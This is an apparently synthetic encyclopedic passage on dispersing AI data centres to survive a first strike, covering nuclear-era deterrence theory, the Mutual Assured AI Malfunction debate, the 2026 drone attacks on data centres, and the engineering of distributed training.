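# Dispersing AI computing to survive a first strike, and its effect on the arms race between states

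## What a first strike on AI computing means and how dispersal answers it

Dispersing AI computing means spreading the machines that train and run AI systems over many separate sites, so that an attack cannot destroy most of them. These machines are specialised chips, and together with the power, cooling and networks they need, they are usually called compute. A state would disperse its compute because it fears a first strike, which is a physical or digital attack meant to disable a rival's AI computing before the rival can use it to decisive effect. Few works discuss the subject at length. Most of the concepts come from American nuclear strategy of the 1950s to the 1970s. Applying them to data centres is an inference that holds better for some concepts than for others.

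### Why AI computing makes a target

AI computing is used for training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs a finished one. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, which work on a single job for weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so engineers pack them close together. Distributed training, in which chips at several distant sites train one model, reduces the need to keep them together but has drawbacks. The largest sites draw close to a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, so they depend on substations, power lines and cooling equipment that can't be moved and take a long time to replace.

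A model is a file, so its owner can keep copies in many secure places, but chips and electrical transformers can't be copied this way. An attacker who wants to set a rival back therefore has more reason to target the compute than the model. Without compute, the rival can neither train its next system nor run its present one at scale.

The motive for such an attack would be fear of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that a state that alone had superintelligence might locate its rivals' missile submarines, or build a missile defence that works, and so cancel their nuclear deterrent. They add that a state that lost control of such a system would endanger everyone else, so rivals have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails. They think some leaders may consider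 sabotage or attacks on data centres rather than wait.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that states have gone to war in the past because they feared a rival's decisive advantage. They are less sure that states would do so over superintelligence. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to picture China or the United States, both nuclear powers, starting a war over activity that looks harmless. They are less doubtful if one side can see that the other's AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. The attacks on data centres in 2026 have made the question less abstract.

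An attack of this sort would be preventive, meaning that it would forestall a future shift in power. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered such an attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme. China was still working towards its first bomb, so it was not about to launch a nuclear attack. A preemptive attack, by contrast, forestalls an attack that the attacker believes to be imminent. Europe's armies felt pressure to attack preemptively in 1914, according to Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Each side believed that whoever moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, and knew that the other believed the same.

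A strike on AI compute would usually be preventive, since a training run is not an attack. It could become preemptive if a state expected an imminent missile attack on its own data centres, which would give it a reason to fire first whatever it thought about superintelligence. Dispersal should weaken both motives. A state that has dispersed its compute can risk waiting, so it has less reason to preempt, and its rivals would gain less from a preventive attack on it.

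### Bombers that invited attack

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) wrote that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it". On this view, deterrence depends on the forces that would survive a first strike. Many commentators in the 1950s thought all-out nuclear war was nearly impossible because both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb, but Wohlstetter thought they had misunderstood what deters an attack. Strategists now call the ability to retaliate after a first strike "second-strike capability".

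Wohlstetter examined a journalist's claim that ten obsolete American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He replied that even if the bombers were at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the lip of the bomb crater, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

Four years earlier, in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) had made the estimate for the real force, the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC). They estimated with at least 95 per cent confidence that by 1960 some 150 Soviet intercontinental missiles, arriving without warning, could destroy over 80 per cent of the bombers. A force so exposed could do the Soviet Union serious harm only by attacking first, which would give Soviet leaders strong reason to attack before it did.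 "A vulnerable SAC is an urgent invitation", they concluded. In the later essay, Wohlstetter compared this kind of vulnerability on both sides to a gun duel in a Western, where drawing first is the only reasonable hope of surviving. If each side can count on hitting back, neither has to hurry, and both can take precautions against starting a war by accident.

Concentrated AI compute resembles the exposed bombers in that it is powerful, expensive, and gathered at a few places that anyone can find. But a surviving bomber can punish the attacker, while a surviving data centre mostly lets its owner keep working. If dispersing compute deters an attack, it does so by making the attack pointless, and the threat of punishment has to come from something else.

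Two recent proposals from RAND, the American research institute that also produced the bomber studies, draw on the nuclear case. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an analogue to guaranteed retaliation, in which a state keeps its ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools". Resilient AI infrastructure is part of this analogue. He offers it as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors that rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. They stress that their strategy is neither a way to win the race to advanced AI nor a way to slow it.

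### Dispersal and the other ways to protect compute

Mazarr lists dispersal together with hiding, active defence, hardening and redundancy, and arguments about stability go wrong when they treat these as the same thing. Dispersal adds targets. Hiding keeps the attacker from learning where the targets are. Hardening makes a single site harder to destroy, for example by burying it. Active defence shoots down missiles or removes intruders from the network. Redundancy means keeping spare chips, transformers and network links so that work can resume after a hit. A state can have some of these without the others, since forty warehouses on a public map are dispersed but neither hidden nor hardened, and a single complex under a mountain is hardened and perhaps hidden but not dispersed.

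All of these aim at survivability, the share of its compute that a state can expect to still work after an attack. An example with invented numbers shows the effect of dispersal alone. Suppose an attacker fires four missiles at four different sites, and each has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. A state with all its compute split equally among four sites can expect to keep 20 per cent of it. A state with the same compute spread equally over forty sites can expect to keep 92 per cent. But if the attacker buys another thirty-six missiles, enough for one at each site, the second state can also expect to keep only 20 per cent.

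Hardening escapes this simple matching of sites against missiles. Wohlstetter and Hoffman used a standard formula for the chance that one missile destroys a small target:

P = 1 − (1/2)^((R/C)²)

Here R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the target, and C is the radius of the circle around the aiming point in which half the missiles land. A bomber in the open had a lethal radius of about 17,400 feet against a half-megaton warhead. If C is three nautical miles (a little over 18,000 feet), P is roughly one half. A moderately strong underground shelter cut R to about 3,600 feet, which lowers P to below 3 per cent, so the attacker needs many missiles instead of one or two.

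Their tests on whole air bases compared the measures alone and in combination. Scattering unsheltered aircraft around a base reduced the expected losses by about a third at best. The moderate shelter reduced the expected damage from one bomb by a factor of about seven, and splitting the sheltered aircraft into two clusters halved the remaining damage. Two clusters with the toughest shelters, whose cost and feasibility nobody yet knew, reduced the expected damage by a factor of about 200.

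These figures depended on missiles missing their targets by miles. Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned that an accurate bomb of very high yield would defeat every such measure they had tried, and missiles have become far more accurate since. Wohlstetter held in 1958 that none of dispersal, shelter, mobility or active defence would protect the bombers on its own, and the measures depend on one another in the same way for data centres. Data centres are also more vulnerable than bombers were to digital attack. Distance does not protect against such an attack, so a single one may disable forty sites that run the same management software.

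Dispersal can be declared or secret. If it is declared, the rival knows how many sites there are and where they are, and the owner relies on their number. If it is secret, the owner relies on the rival not knowing these things. The closest nuclear parallel is the difference between air bases, which Soviet planners could locate precisely, and the Polaris missile submarines then in development, which would move around and stay hidden. Wohlstetter rated the submarines highly for their ability to survive an attack but worried about whether orders would reach them afterwards.

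The parallel is loose because data centres do not move. A rival could learn how many submarines the United States had without knowing where any of them was. But a rival can count only the data centres it has found, and it can target those from then on. Secrecy would also favour some states over others. Wohlstetter expected a totalitarian country to conceal its forces much better than a democracy could.

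Secret dispersal therefore protects compute by defeating monitoring (watching a rival's activity by any means), but it also damages verification (checking compliance with an agreed rule). Declared dispersal gives inspectors more sites to visit but conceals none of them. It might even make their task easier, because a violator has to hide more to gain an advantage when forces are larger and better protected. Wohlstetter argued that if an agreement left both sides with small and vulnerable forces, a violator could gain an overwhelming advantage by hiding a few weapons, and no inspection scheme would be likely to work. He was writing about nuclear weapons, and whether his argument applies to compute depends on how much a hidden stock of chips could achieve.

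### The security dilemma and two kinds of stability

Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large was bound to threaten any country with overseas trade or colonies, whatever Britain intended. Jervis argues that the dilemma eases when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defending is easier than attacking. Other states would struggle to tell whether dispersed compute is defensive, because a data centre built as insurance holds the same chips as one built to get ahead.

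Jervis gives reasons both to welcome and to fear a rival that a surprise attack cannot destroy. Such a rival has time and room for error, so it need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. But its safety can also let it exploit others, and Jervis thought the best arrangement was one in which a state's protection could not be used to threaten anybody. Compute fits that description poorly, because the chips that survive an attack keep training the models that the other state feared.

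Strategists distinguish crisis stability, in which neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis, from arms-race stability, in which neither side has reason to build more because of what the other builds. Jervis draws the same distinction by asking whether it is better for rivals to attack or to wait with the forces they already have, and how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. If that amount is less than a dollar, each reaction is smaller than the increase that provoked it, and the build-up tapers off.

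A single measure can make a surprise attack less attractive in a crisis and also feed the arms race. An extra bomber base is an example, although Wohlstetter did not describe it in these terms. Spreading the bombers over more bases inside a radar warning net forces the enemy to mount a larger raid, which is easier to detect and somewhat harder to coordinate, so a surprise attack looks less promising. But the new base also gives the enemy a reason to build more missiles. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile that could eliminate it cost perhaps sixteen million. After allowing for missiles that fail or miss, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at some ten to one or better in the attacker's favour. The enemy can therefore answer each new base cheaply, the defender then needs another, and both arsenals grow. Wohlstetter judged that dispersal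 had "only a brief useful life" as the main defence of the bombers.

It is unclear whether the ratio for data centres is as bad. A large one costs billions of dollars and a missile that could wreck it costs a few million, which looks worse than the bomber case. But a state can divide the chips it already has among more sites, paying only for the extra buildings, power connections and network links.

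Dispersing compute raises three questions: whether it makes states less inclined to strike first, whether it speeds up the arms race as each side builds in response to the other, and whether it prevents the monitoring that any agreed restraint would depend on.

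## How credible the threat of attack on AI data centres is

Dispersing compute costs money, and is worth it only if a rival might attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would, and their deterrence scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on that expectation. Their critics mostly doubt that rivals would attack, at least in ways the victim would notice and respond to. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all struck data centres, in wars that had other causes.

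### MAIM as its authors put it

The proposal, made in March 2025, rests on two premises. The first is that states fear a rival will either use superintelligence to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Promises would not calm this fear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The second premise is that AI projects are easy to damage. If both hold, a state that is falling behind has the motive and the means to sabotage the leader.

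Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, spell out the rest of the argument using China as the state that is behind. In this argument, China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. The result is a balance in which neither state develops AI as fast as it can and neither attacks.

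Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the sabotage as a series of escalating steps. A state would begin with espionage to learn how far its rival has progressed. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The authors thought states would probably not need the physical attacks. Doubts about whether a state would take one of these steps don't automatically apply to the others. China might never bomb a data centre in Texas, for example, but still tamper with a training run there.

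They also advise states to build large data centres far from cities, as Cold War planners proposed for missile bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This makes the threat more credible, because a leader who expects few deaths has less reason to hold back. Their other advice includes telling rivals in advance which projects would provoke sabotage, agreeing on ways to verify what each side is doing, and not fortifying AI projects against attack.

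Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the AI powers are already in this position, so no treaty has to create it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether this was a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of the proposal replied beneath their article that it was both. The prediction is that states can already watch and cripple any AI project that needs a vast concentration of compute, and have an incentive to do so. The recommendation is that they should keep things that way even if AI development comes to need less concentrated compute. The prediction does not cover whether a particular leader would order an attack.

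Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack after it happens, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Both would usually be called preventive, since neither responds to an imminent attack. The comparison also overlooks that the AI case is harder, because China and the United States have nuclear weapons to retaliate with and Iran had none.

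### What a leader would have to weigh

Whether an attack makes sense to the leader who would order it depends mostly on three estimates. Let p be the chance that the rival's project, left alone, would let the rival dominate the leader's country. Let s be the chance that the attack would prevent this, and e the chance that it would lead to nuclear war. If D is the harm of domination and W the harm of nuclear war, then, leaving other costs aside, the attack is worth it when

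p × s × D > e × W

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a leader thinks domination and nuclear war equally bad, puts p at 30 per cent and gives a missile attack an even chance of success. The leader should then attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below 15 per cent, or below 7.5 per cent if domination seems half as bad as nuclear war. Covert sabotage might have only a one-in-five chance of working, which lowers those limits to 6 and 3 per cent, but it would still be justified on either view if it carried a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war. This is the main reason to take the lower rungs of the ladder more seriously than the upper ones.

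Burdette and Demelash (2025) weigh this far more thoroughly in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They set out the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or exceed human abilities. They rate the likelihood of a preventive attack as low, close to the opposite extreme from Hendrycks and his co-authors, but their estimate depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, discussed the version that RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. He answered the question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI."

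Clark concluded that people who work on AI policy generally want governments to understand how powerful AI may become, but a government that is fully persuaded of this has more reason to attack a rival. He still thought informing policymakers was the natural choice, though not an obviously safe one. An estimate of the risk made today could also go out of date quickly, because a convincing demonstration of AI's power would change what leaders believe within weeks, while their arsenals and data centres stayed the same.

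### How leaders judge the danger

Chinese leaders would probably know a good deal about an American project. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, expects China to follow American AI development closely and doubts that American security is good enough to prevent it. But according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. A leader who shares that doubt could see even the largest training run in history as only a waste of money.

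Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security services don't wait for such debates to end. These services routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low, and many American national security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja see no reason to think Chinese analysts are less alert. The plans would therefore exist before leaders had made up their minds. This seems right for espionage and for preparing cyberattacks. It doesn't show that a head of government would approve an attack that could start a war, a decision outside any agency's routine mandate.

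There is also disagreement about whether the danger is real. Wildeford and Delaney observe that from 2022 to 2025 the United States led China by only about six months, and that AI advanced at a pace others could absorb. If that continues, no state will gain a lead that would justify a war. They also think that, under current security, China very likely could steal a model it had failed to build. And a state could harden its nuclear forces enough to keep its deterrent against a rival with better AI.

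Supporters of MAIM reply that a lead of a few months may not stay small. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, a process Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, each month of lead could matter far more. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of work at the old pace. Stealing the leader's model would still help a rival catch up, but only if the rival stole it in time and had enough compute to use it.

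A state might attack even if its fears about a rival's AI are mistaken. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They accept that fears of a disarming attack may be unjustified, but warn that such fears could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore look at the same project and reach opposite conclusions about the balance of power, and each could go to war expecting to win.

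### The missing threshold

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that AI development has no such trigger, and Mazarr repeats the objection in his own later proposal. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem. A state can advance towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, so its rival never reaches a point where waiting is clearly worse than striking.

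Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI merely assists people. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI by themselves, disruption "would clearly be warranted". The definition is reasonably clear, but AI may take over research gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge whether people in a laboratory still direct the work or only approve it.

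David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving a rival no time to respond even if it recognised what was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If those projections turned out wrong, they say, states could use the same transparency arrangements to agree on an earlier line with a wider margin. That would work only if the arrangements already existed, and states would again face the difficulty of calling some ordinary stage of AI development an act of war.

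Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws also constrain people despite using imprecise words such as "reasonable".

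I don't think the comparison with cyberattacks settles the matter. A blackout is a public event, so the only doubt would be whether it was bad enough to justify the response. With an AI project, the rival may not know what has happened at all. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses this weakness. An ambiguous threat can still frighten a state that knows how its own project looks from outside, but it works less well if that state believes nobody can observe the project.

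Poor visibility can also make attacks more likely. Rehman and colleagues worry that a state might misread a rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but say it comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right, but a state deciding whether to protect its data centres should care less about the source of the danger than about the fact that it could be attacked when it believes it has crossed no line.

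### What an attack could achieve

Rehman and colleagues also object that an attacker might face hundreds of targets. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild what it lost or move training to another site, and that cyberattacks alone might not stop a project. Part of the work, such as developing better algorithms, does not depend on a particular building.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the few sites that matter most are hard to protect. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Protecting all this would take much time and effort, which a company or state in a race would rather spend on getting ahead.

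The two sides are partly counting different targets. A country may have hundreds of data centres, but its most advanced training run uses the chips at only one or a few of them. Stopping that run would mean attacking those few sites, while keeping the project from starting again elsewhere would mean attacking many more, repeatedly. Sabotage therefore looks plausible as a way to delay a rival's programme by months, but much less plausible as a way to end it. The delay is more likely to be worth a war to a state that expects to use it to catch up or negotiate from a better position than to one with no plan beyond the attack.

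The threat of delay is also a weak deterrent. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, write that the damage to a state from halting its own AI development would be "essentially the same" as from a MAIM attack, since either way it loses the programme. Deterrence normally makes complying better for a state than defying. If both lead to the same loss, a determined state may as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

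That objection is overstated for missile strikes. A state that gives up its bid for superintelligence can still use its data centres for ordinary AI products, which it could not do if they were destroyed. For covert sabotage the objection is, if anything, understated. A state that loses one training run to tampering can repair the fault and start again, so it loses less than it would by stopping. Sabotage is therefore the attack a state is most likely to carry out, but it deters less than missile strikes, which leaders would be most afraid to order.

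Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. If the threat applies to especially dangerous methods such as the recursion, the rival may choose safer ones. If the rival ignores the threat, it must spend money and effort protecting its project, which leaves less for research. They do not think any state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences against such a response. But they accept that the threat may partly lead rivals to protect their projects, and dispersal is one way they could do so.

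### Nuclear weapons and blame

The main reason to doubt that a state would attack data centres in the United States or China is the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would therefore have to consider that risk even if it used only cyberattacks, and a missile strike on an American data centre would probably carry a greater one. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. In the notation above, they would think W much larger than D, or e too high.

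Wildeford and Delaney think the United States could try to strengthen that fear by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects, and making it hard for China to judge how far American AI development had progressed. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be if the two sides had no clear understanding of what would provoke an attack. They add that ordinary opinion does much to protect data centres, because training an AI is a normal, legitimate activity and firing missiles at a data centre is not, so a leader who attacked would look like the aggressor.

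Hendrycks and Khoja expect that opinion to change. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that national security experts will become more willing to accept sabotage in self-defence once they understand the implications of superintelligence. They regard sabotage as a proportionate response to an aggressive bid for dominance. They may eventually be right, but opinion would have to change before a crisis for the threat to be believable during it. It would also have to change in the state making the bid, which has an incentive to keep describing its data centres as peaceful.

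Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would go to war over AI, and add that an attack might fail to eliminate a rival's programme. But they don't think nuclear weapons rule out an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. They think a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

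They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute. An AI race would add to the tension there and make a crisis more likely to turn into a war. Such a war could cut off the supply of new chips even if no one attacked a data centre, and spreading data centres around the country would not prevent that.

Most of the debate assumes that the attacker would be China or the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a state has no lead to protect and few data centres to lose if its victim struck back. Russia also has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, which would give the victim reason to hesitate before retaliating. The sceptical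 arguments of Burdette and Demelash and of Wildeford and Delaney do not rule out this case, but a Russian attack on the United States would carry at least as great a risk of nuclear war as a Chinese one.

Covert sabotage avoids much of this danger as long as the victim can't tell who did it. Wildeford and Delaney count difficult attribution as a weakness of MAIM, because nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state that expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out. I find their reply more convincing, and they could have added that an attacker who expects to stay hidden has less to fear from retaliation and so is more likely to act.

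However, Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited sabotage to warn that a line has been crossed, and secrecy undermines that warning. If a project fails for no visible reason, its owner may blame a software fault and try again. If the owner does suspect sabotage, it may suspect the wrong state.

A government might be slow to work out what had happened after an attack on a data centre. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour war games, run between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acted as American policymakers facing a Chinese campaign. The campaign exploited public anger about AI and job losses, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack in time to decide on a response. The games are no evidence that China would launch such an attack, because it was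 part of the scenario. They do suggest that a physical attack might not look like an act of war at first, particularly if local opponents of a data centre had motives of their own.

### War games and a model of the race

RAND has also begun to test directly when a state would attack. Its *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about the race between the United States and China to reach AGI. A competitor might attack parts of the other's AI ecosystem with military force, cyber warfare or other means outside normal peacetime behaviour, to secure a lead or keep the other from reaching AGI first. The game is meant to show under what conditions competitors would do this, and what makes the competition more or less stable as it unfolds.

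Breakwater also examines how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect players' behaviour and their tolerance of risk. Clark's reading of Burdette and Demelash depends on these beliefs, which researchers can vary in a game but not in historical cases. RAND describes the findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, and a game of this kind cannot support stronger conclusions. Players face no real losses if they misjudge, so they may take risks that a real leader would refuse. Games are better at revealing options and misunderstandings that nobody had thought of than at estimating how often a real government would attack.

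*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) takes a more abstract approach, using game theory to model the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. Earlier theorists looked for equilibria in the nuclear competition in much the same way. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. Where it lies depends on the payoffs the modeller assumes for each player. Hendrycks and his critics disagree largely about these payoffs, especially how a real leader would weigh delaying a rival's project against a small risk of nuclear war. A model can make assumptions about the payoffs explicit, but it does not determine what the payoffs are.

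### What the attacks of 2026 add

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said the strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted the power supply and set off fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage, as Martin (2026) reports for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk to AI*. In September, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of these sites.

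Most customers had resumed operations elsewhere by then, either by restoring backups in other regions or by copying the data that remained accessible. The only data lost had been stored in a single place.

In October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres owned by Yandex, which Martin compares to Google in its importance to Russian life. Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. The following week it hit an unfinished data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

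Ukraine struck the sites that house Yandex's three supercomputers. These run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace because it lacks access to advanced American technology. Martin expects the attacks to set back Russian AI further but to have minimal effect on the global race. A university aligned with the Kremlin estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. A country that can buy chips freely would recover sooner than Russia. American export controls might keep China from replacing its best chips, so a strike of the same size could set China back for longer than it would the United States.

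These attacks confirm some of what Hendrycks and Khoja say about the vulnerability of data centres. Data centres are large, fixed in place and full of systems that depend on one another, and drones were enough to put several out of action. Martin contrasts data centres with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026.

The attacks also cast doubt on the advice to build AI data centres away from cities. At least two of the Yandex sites provided ordinary cloud services as well as AI computing, and the disruption affected people far from the explosions. Putting such a site in a remote place would protect its neighbours but not the people who depend on its services. To limit the harm to civilians, a state would also have to keep its AI projects in buildings used for nothing else, which would show an attacker which buildings to target.

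None of the attacks was meant to stop a frontier AI project. Ukraine was retaliating in a war that had gone on since 2022, and Iran struck during a war of its own. The strike on Sberbank's unfinished site comes closest to prevention in its effect, because it removed capacity that Russia was still building, but Martin describes it only as a continuation of the same campaign. The attacks therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a government would start a war because it feared a rival's future AI.

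None of these attacks targeted the main sites of a nuclear-armed leader in AI. The AWS data centres belonged to an American company but stood in Gulf states that have no nuclear weapons. Ukraine attacked data centres in Russia despite Russia's nuclear arsenal, so nuclear weapons do not deter such attacks in every war. But Russia had already invaded Ukraine and struck Ukrainian data centres. If China or the United States struck the other's data centres in peacetime, it would start a war between nuclear powers, and critics of MAIM find it hard to imagine either state doing so.

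The attacks do make it more believable that data centres would be targets in a war that had already started for another reason. If China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan, each could want to disable the other's compute whatever it believed about superintelligence, and could cite what other states had done in 2026 as precedent. Wildeford and Delaney thought ordinary opinion protected data centres, but that protection is now weaker, at least in wartime. For a government deciding whether to protect its compute, a wartime attack looks more likely than a surprise strike in peacetime, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an intelligence recursion.

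Iran has gone furthest in threatening a site built for advanced AI, with an explicit threat against Stargate UAE, a campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. In October its security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Martin doubts that AWS, Microsoft, Oracle or Google can reasonably promise customers that their sites in the region will not be attacked again.

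## What it takes to spread AI computing over many sites

A company can run a finished model at fifty sites without much trouble, because each copy works on its own. Training a new model across those sites is much harder, because they have to keep combining their results. Engineers have made such training easier since 2023, mostly to cope with slow networks, failing chips and electricity shortages rather than to survive air raids.

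The world's AI compute is less concentrated than the debate about first strikes suggests. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the total at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit). The largest data centres each held about 300,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. The count covers only Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so it is a poor guide to China, which also uses Huawei's. A world total also doesn't show how concentrated compute is within each country, and a small country may have most of its chips on one campus. For a large AI power, though, the concentration of its biggest training run still matters most.

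### Why engineers keep training chips together

A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and work out how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors. This set of proposed changes is the gradient. The simplest way to share the work is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy. Each group must wait for this exchange to finish before starting the next step, because otherwise the copies would begin to differ.

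A model with one trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, has a gradient of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and exchanging it at each step takes at least 16 seconds over a link of 1 terabit per second. If the calculation itself takes 5 seconds a step, the chips are idle about three-quarters of the time. Epoch AI calculates that contributors uploading at 60 megabits per second over home connections would need about 5,000 years to train a model of 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek V3, this way.

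The sites can either use much faster links or exchange results less often. If they exchange once every 500 steps, each 16-second exchange adds an average of 0.03 seconds a step, and the 1-terabit link is fast enough.

### Twenty-three sites on one network

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for using faster links to spread a 10-gigawatt training run across the eastern United States. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters at 23 data centres, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of private optical fibre would connect the sites.

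The plan allows about 5 seconds for the calculation in each step and a quarter of a second for exchanging data between sites. A signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre, so distance is hardly a problem. The amount of data is a bigger problem, because each pair of neighbouring sites needs a link of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million ($290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches). The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers $150 billion. A run that takes 100 days at a single site would take at most five days longer if spread over the 23 sites.

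Nobody has built this network, which is meant to find enough power. It has a weakness for a state that expects an attack, because all 23 sites have to finish each step together. Losing any one halts the run until engineers or software work round the gap. An attacker who only wanted to interrupt the run would have 23 targets to choose from instead of one.

The remedy looks fairly cheap, since two complete networks would still cost less than 1 per cent as much as the buildings. Google already has software that lets a training run continue on the chips still working after a failure, though the run has to pause. If one site of average size were permanently lost, the other 22 would still have about 96 per cent of the compute.

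### Exchanging results less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site starts from the same copy of the model and takes many steps on its own data without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved. If M sites start from the parameters θ_old, and site m arrives at θ_m, the average movement is

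Δ = (1/M) × [(θ_old − θ_1) + (θ_old − θ_2) + … + (θ_old − θ_M)]

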